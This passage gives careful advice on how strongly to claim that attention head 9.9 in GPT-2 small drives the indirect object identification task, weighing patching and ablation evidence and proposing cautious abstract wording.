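The original claim could mean that head 9.9 is enough to produce the right answer, that the model needs it, or that it works out which name is right. The first reading has some support on these prompts. The second has little, because other heads largely compensate for the loss of all three Name Movers. The 5% figure comes from Wang and colleagues, but Gong and colleagues got 11%, so this result should also be reported with its method.

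The third reading goes furthest beyond the evidence. Restoring head 9.9's output also restores the result of the earlier heads that detect the repeated name. A paper could reasonably claim that 9.9 copies the name, but only by assuming that the head does the same thing in normal use as in the patched run. The test of the head's weights and its strong attention to the indirect object on ordinary prompts both support this assumption. The claim would be harder to extend to new sentences if 9.9 often attended elsewhere on them while the model still gave the right name.

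An abstract doesn't have room for all this, but it can avoid the word "responsible" by stating the result like this: "On templated IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, restoring head 9.9 recovers more of the model's preference for the right name than restoring any other head, although removing it reduces that preference only slightly."
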